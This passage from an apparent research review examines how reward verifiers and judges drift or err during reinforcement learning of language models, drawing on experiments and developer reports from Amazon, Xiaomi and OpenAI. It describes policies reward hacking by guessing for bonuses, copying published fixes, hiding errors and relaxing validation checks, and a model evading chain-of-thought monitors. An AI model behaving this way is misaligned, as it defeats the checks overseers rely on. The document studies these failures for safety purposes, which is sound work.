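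The training test distinguishes the share of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes from the amount, which is the number it confidently passes as a percentage of all responses. Suppose a policy gives 200 harmful responses out of 1,000 early in training, and the judge confidently passes 20 of them. Later the policy gives 40 out of 1,000, and the judge confidently passes 10. The share has risen from 10% to 25%, so the judge has become less reliable on the harmful responses that remain, but the amount has fallen from 2% to 1%. The procedure accepts this run because fewer harmful responses get through. A significant rise in the amount counts as a failure, and unclear results go to the human audit.

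The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. With Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts, harmful output fell in all 11 runs according to the main reference judge, Qwen3Guard. Seven runs passed outright and four went to the audit. The share rose in most of them, so the judge drifted while the policy became safer.

The form of the reward made a large difference. In two Llama runs, a response received a reward of 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below 50% and 0 otherwise. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs, probably because a response just below the cutoff already received the full reward, so the policy had no incentive to make it safer. But in Li and colleagues' critic experiment, a cutoff stabilised training by removing the incentive to exploit the critic's length bias. Whether a cutoff helps therefore depends on where the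 verifier's errors lie.

The results also depend on the reference grader. When WildGuard supplied the reward, a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, detected a significant rise in one of two runs. In the audit of late outputs, people confirmed 10 confident misses. The stronger judge meant to catch uncertain cases detected none of these 10, and no frontier model detected more than one. A developer who used one of these models in place of the human audit would have missed nearly all of them.

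The Llama runs used the old version of Jev and the Qwen runs used the new one, so no policy trained against both. The update changed few verdicts on existing responses in the fixed test, but even combined with the training runs, this doesn't establish that a developer could switch versions in the middle of a run without harm. WildGuard went through only the first three of the four stages that the procedure requires for a replacement.

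### Labels, computation and the errors tested

The methods differ greatly in what they demand from a developer and in how broad the tests were.

| Method | Trusted labels | Additional computation | Errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope sampling, clinical notes | 8 notes per rubric, graded by a model | A training run against the uncorrected judge | Mostly invented vital signs |
| Rubric revision in *VeriFine* | 612 driving situations for revising the rubric, plus an annotated reference set | Retraining the student judge and the policy in each round | Errors in driving explanations |
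| PRIME | A checker's verdict on every output | Training a second model throughout | Errors in scoring reasoning steps |
| Classifier updates in *EvoHIL* | The operator's confirmations | Retraining a small image classifier | Changes of scene and lighting |
| A perfect checker at intervals | 10% or 50% of training outputs | Little, if the checker is a program | Planted errors in arithmetic |
| Re-validation of Jev | An existing labelled test set and 200 audited responses | 14 cents for rescoring, plus new training runs | One version update and one replacement |

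Eight clinical labels were enough to reveal one conspicuous problem, but they would be unlikely to uncover dozens of unrelated errors. *VeriFine* used about 75 times as many labels and dealt with a wider range of mistakes. Neither count includes the labels needed to confirm that a correction worked, which can outnumber those used to make it. In *VeriFine*, the separate test of the judge alone contained 732 situations.

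The comparison with fixed verifiers is also uneven, because in the clinical and driving experiments each corrected judge trained a new policy from the original starting point. That is a clean way to compare judges, but a developer who discovers drift late in a long run may not want to discard the policy. A corrected judge will stop rewarding the bad behaviour, but if the policy now rarely produces the good alternative, GRPO will have few good outputs to reinforce. Going back to a checkpoint from before the reward gap opened avoids that problem but requires repeating the training steps since then.

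## What developers report from their own training runs

A company training a large model can rarely restart from the base policy each time somebody corrects a judge, so it has to choose its verifiers in advance and deal with their errors while training continues. In 2026, Amazon, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and OpenAI each published accounts of how they do this. The accounts describe many precautions but contain few measurements of the verifiers.

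### Amazon's order of training

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the first reinforcement learning stages used answer checkers and unit tests. The last stage used a reward model to improve open-ended answers. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit how long the policy trained under it.

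Putting the reward-model stage last doesn't by itself make that stage shorter. The main benefit is that no later training builds on habits the policy picked up by exploiting the reward model, though this also means no later training can correct them.

For mathematics and programming, the researchers kept a problem only if a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced at least one answer that the verifier accepted. This removes problems whose wrong answer keys or broken tests would reject every correct answer, but not problems whose verifiers accept wrong answers. In the stage that trained the model to work in a terminal, some attempts failed because the sandbox didn't start or the tests timed out. The researchers dropped these attempts; scoring them zero would have added false negatives.

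### One reward model and three sets of prompts

The reward model in the last stage was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues kept it fixed because they wanted a recipe that others could reproduce without collecting new human labels.

Before training, the developers had the reward model score the preferred and rejected responses in three public datasets. The preferred responses scored higher by an average of 6.7 points on HelpSteer3, 5.0 on Arena Human Preference and 4.2 on HH-RLHF. By this measure, the reward model looked most reliable on HelpSteer3. But when they trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The final run used HH-RLHF, where the difference was smallest.

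So a test on existing responses poorly predicted how the reward model would behave in training, as Huang and colleagues found for answer checkers. The evidence about the reward model is weaker because the researchers give no figures for the trial runs. The prompts also differed in subject and difficulty, so errors in the reward model may not explain all the harm.

Every five steps, the researchers used the same reward model that was used in training to score the policy's answers to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark not used in training. This check can show whether gains carry over to new prompts, but it can't reveal reward hacking, because an answer style that earns undeserved reward on one set of prompts will probably do so on another.

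Better evidence comes from a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which compared the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. During the last stage, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. The reward model was therefore accurate enough to improve the policy.

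These win rates come only from the start and end of the stage, so they can't show whether quality peaked in between. The stage was also short, and Amazon released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Policies took longer than that to start exploiting the planted judge biases, so the Amazon run may have ended before serious drift could develop.

### Loopholes that Amazon closed

In the stage that taught the model to search the web, a 32-billion-parameter judge compared each final answer with a reference answer. The reward originally included a bonus for putting an answer in the required box, and the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls.

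Under the new rule, a policy can still earn the full reward by answering from memory and running two irrelevant searches. The researchers acknowledge this and read the policy's search records to look for it, but they don't report how often it happens.

They had a similar experience with rubrics for instruction following. Their final rubrics listed only required criteria, and answers became shorter during training. When they also gave credit for optional content, with about ten criteria per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to meet as many criteria as possible. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation of why their medical answers grew longer, though again without figures.

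The search judge also sometimes gave the same answer different scores. GRPO can magnify such noise because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 answers score 0 and the other scores 0.1, perhaps because the judge gave it too much partial credit. That answer gets an advantage of +3.75, the same as if it had scored 1. If the update only subtracts the group's average, the advantage is 0.09 for a score of 0.1 and 0.94 for a score of 1.

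Chang and colleagues compared the two methods in otherwise identical runs. The pass rate on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% over the run without the division, and from 49.7% to 58.7% over the run with it. It was higher without the division at every evaluation. Changing the update rule thus reduced the effect of the judge's errors without making the judge more accurate.

### How Xiaomi checks its tests before training

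*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) covers two Xiaomi models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. At each step, the policy made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. About two-thirds of the tasks involved programming. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model, 12.7% of it on graders.

Before training, Xiaomi audited the tests for each programming task.

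1. A coding agent attempted the task four times.
2. A second agent, the auditor, received the task description, the tests and a full record of all four attempts.
3. The auditor wrote down what a correct solution required and judged each attempt against it.
4. If an attempt passed the tests but the auditor judged it wrong, Xiaomi flagged a possible false positive. If an attempt failed but the auditor judged it correct, Xiaomi flagged a possible false negative.

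Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times on tasks with a known solution, to remove those whose results varied from run to run.

The audit covers both kinds of error, but the auditor could see the test results, which may have influenced its judgment. Four attempts are also too few to reliably find a rare error in any one task. If the agent has a 1% chance of producing a wrongly accepted program on each attempt, four attempts will include one only about 4% of the time. Auditing thousands of tasks makes it much easier to find errors that many of them share.

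Xiaomi used a "hack agent" to look for rarer problems by deliberately trying to earn the reward without doing the task. In early experiments, MiMo had often found the published fix for a software bug instead of working out its own, for example by installing a newer version of the program and copying the corrected code. The hack agent started from known tricks like this and searched for new ones. Xiaomi closed the gaps and reran the agent until it could find no exploit in any environment. The agent found many exploits that had never appeared in training, so the search covered more than a sample of the policy's ordinary outputs would have.

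Most of these repairs didn't change the tests. Deleting leftover files and cutting off network access block two ways of obtaining the published fix, but the tests would still accept it. The repairs therefore work only as long as the policy finds no other way to get that fix.

Xiaomi replaced the verifier for cybersecurity tasks in which the policy had to write an input that triggered a particular bug. An existing method accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. That method wrongly rejects a correct input if the repair was incomplete. Xiaomi's checker instead accepts an input only if the type and location of the crash match a stored report. It always returns the same result for the same crash report, though it could still accept an input that triggers a different bug of the same type in the same place.

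Xiaomi scored office tasks against rubrics, using programs and a language model together. The language model was Xiaomi's own, taken from the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so an outside provider's version changes could not affect it. But the policy kept improving while the judge stayed at that earlier stage, and in the rubric experiments, weaker judges lost accuracy under similar conditions.

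### What a hack rate below 2% means

During training, a grading agent examined groups of attempts at the same programming task in which some passed the tests and others failed. It could read the code and run further tests. If it found evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both models.

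This is one of the few figures any developer has published for reward hacking over a whole run, but it differs from the verifier's false positive rate. It excludes incorrect programs that pass weak tests without copying anything. It also includes copied fixes, even if the code is correct. A correct copy is a false positive only if the true reward requires the policy to solve the problem itself.

The figure also depends on how many hacks the grader catches. If it catches 80% of them early in training and 20% later, a confirmed share that stays at 1% would mean that actual hacking rose from 1.25% to 5%. The detection rate could fall because training penalises only the hacks that the grader detects, which favours the ones it misses. Wong and colleagues saw a policy adapt to a probe in this way. Xiaomi would need to publish the grader's detection rate at several checkpoints to rule out such a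 fall.

The grader also ranked the attempts that passed. Let $R_i$ be the reward of attempt $i$ after any correction for hacking, $\bar R$ the group's average, and $A_i=R_i-\bar R$ the advantage. The grader gives each passing attempt a quality factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and its new advantage is

$$A_i'=\lambda f_i A_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sum_{j} A_j}{\sum_{j} f_jA_j},$$

where both sums cover only the passing attempts. If four of 16 attempts pass, each starts with an advantage of 0.75. With quality factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their new advantages are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total stays at 3, and the failed attempts keep their advantage of −0.25. In practice, Xiaomi also limits $\lambda$ and then recentres the advantages.

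This design limits the damage from a bad ranking, which can't by itself turn a failed attempt into a rewarded one. Wrongly flagging a passing attempt as hacking is more serious. If the grader does this to one of the four passing attempts, that attempt's advantage falls from 0.75 to −0.19, so training discourages a correct solution.

Xiaomi compared smaller training runs with and without this grader. Without it, the policy's attempts quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit. Separate audits found that the policy increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specifically to suit the evaluation. These are ways to pass more tests without writing better code. With the grader, the policy tended to make smaller, more precise changes, and its pass rate on an outside benchmark kept improving through step 52.

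This comparison is the closest any of these developers comes to a controlled test of drift. It suggests that unit tests alone became a worse guide to code quality as training went on. However, Xiaomi doesn't report how often each bad habit occurred. The grader both penalised hacks and rewarded tidy code, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

### OpenAI's graders and monitors

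OpenAI discloses much less about its graders. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe those changes or give the graders' error rates.

OpenAI reports on monitors that look for misbehaviour in Astra's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

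As with Xiaomi's hack rate, part of the fall in flags could be due to the monitor missing more cases. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, and the evasion OpenAI observed came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI can't tell from the number of flags how much behaviour improved unless it also measures how many cases the monitor misses.

If a grader reads the chain of thought and lowers the reward for suspicious reasoning, the policy may learn to leave that reasoning out. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, graders saw chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.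 Outsiders rarely review a developer's account of its own training in this way.

OpenAI has since proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should hide the chain of thought from automated graders, adjust graders to penalise exploits, and review training data both by hand and with agents. They should also monitor training live and pause a run automatically when a serious alert occurs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These commitments concern procedure, so they don't show how accurate any grader was.

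### Comparing the accounts

The table lists the verifiers that the three companies describe in most detail.

| Developer and task | Verifier | Refreshed, and how often | What the developer measured | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, mathematics and programming | Answer checkers and unit tests | No refresh reported | Training reward and benchmark scores | How it filtered problems, and scores before and after |
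| Amazon, instruction following | Programs and a judge model | No refresh reported; optional criteria tried and rejected | Answer length and benchmark scores | Scores before and after; the length problem, without figures |
| Amazon, web search | 32-billion-parameter judge | Bonus removed after the policy exploited it | Pass rate on held-out questions every five steps | Scores from a stronger judge before and after |
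| Amazon, open-ended answers | Fixed public reward model | No | The same model's scores on outside prompts every five steps | Win rates from another judge before and after |
| Xiaomi, programming | Unit tests and a grading agent | Environments revised after regular audits; interval not given | Share of attempts with confirmed hacking | Below 2% throughout |
| Xiaomi, office tasks | Programs and a fixed in-house model | Rubrics revised before training | Benchmark scores | How it revised the rubrics |
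| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Graders of unspecified type | Grading changed since earlier models; no schedule given | Flags from monitors, and how easily the model evades them | About half as many serious flags as its predecessor |

Most of the measurements in the table are benchmark scores, which show whether training helped overall, and none is a verifier's error rate at successive checkpoints. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, for example, the larger Xiaomi model improved from 58.4% to 72.6%. That is good evidence that its rewards were broadly sound, but it doesn't rule out drift, since Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy also improved overall under a weak judge.

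Few of the accounts include a comparison run. Xiaomi's test of its grading agent and Amazon's test of the update rule are exceptions, but neither compares a fixed verifier with a refreshed one. The best evidence on refreshing verifiers therefore still comes from the controlled experiments, although they used much smaller models.

Companies also mostly describe runs that produced a model they were willing to release. A run that failed because its reward model broke down may appear only as a sentence about a rejected setting, as Amazon's HelpSteer3 trial does, or not at all. So even if every published account described a run without drift, those accounts wouldn't show how often drift ruins training at this scale.
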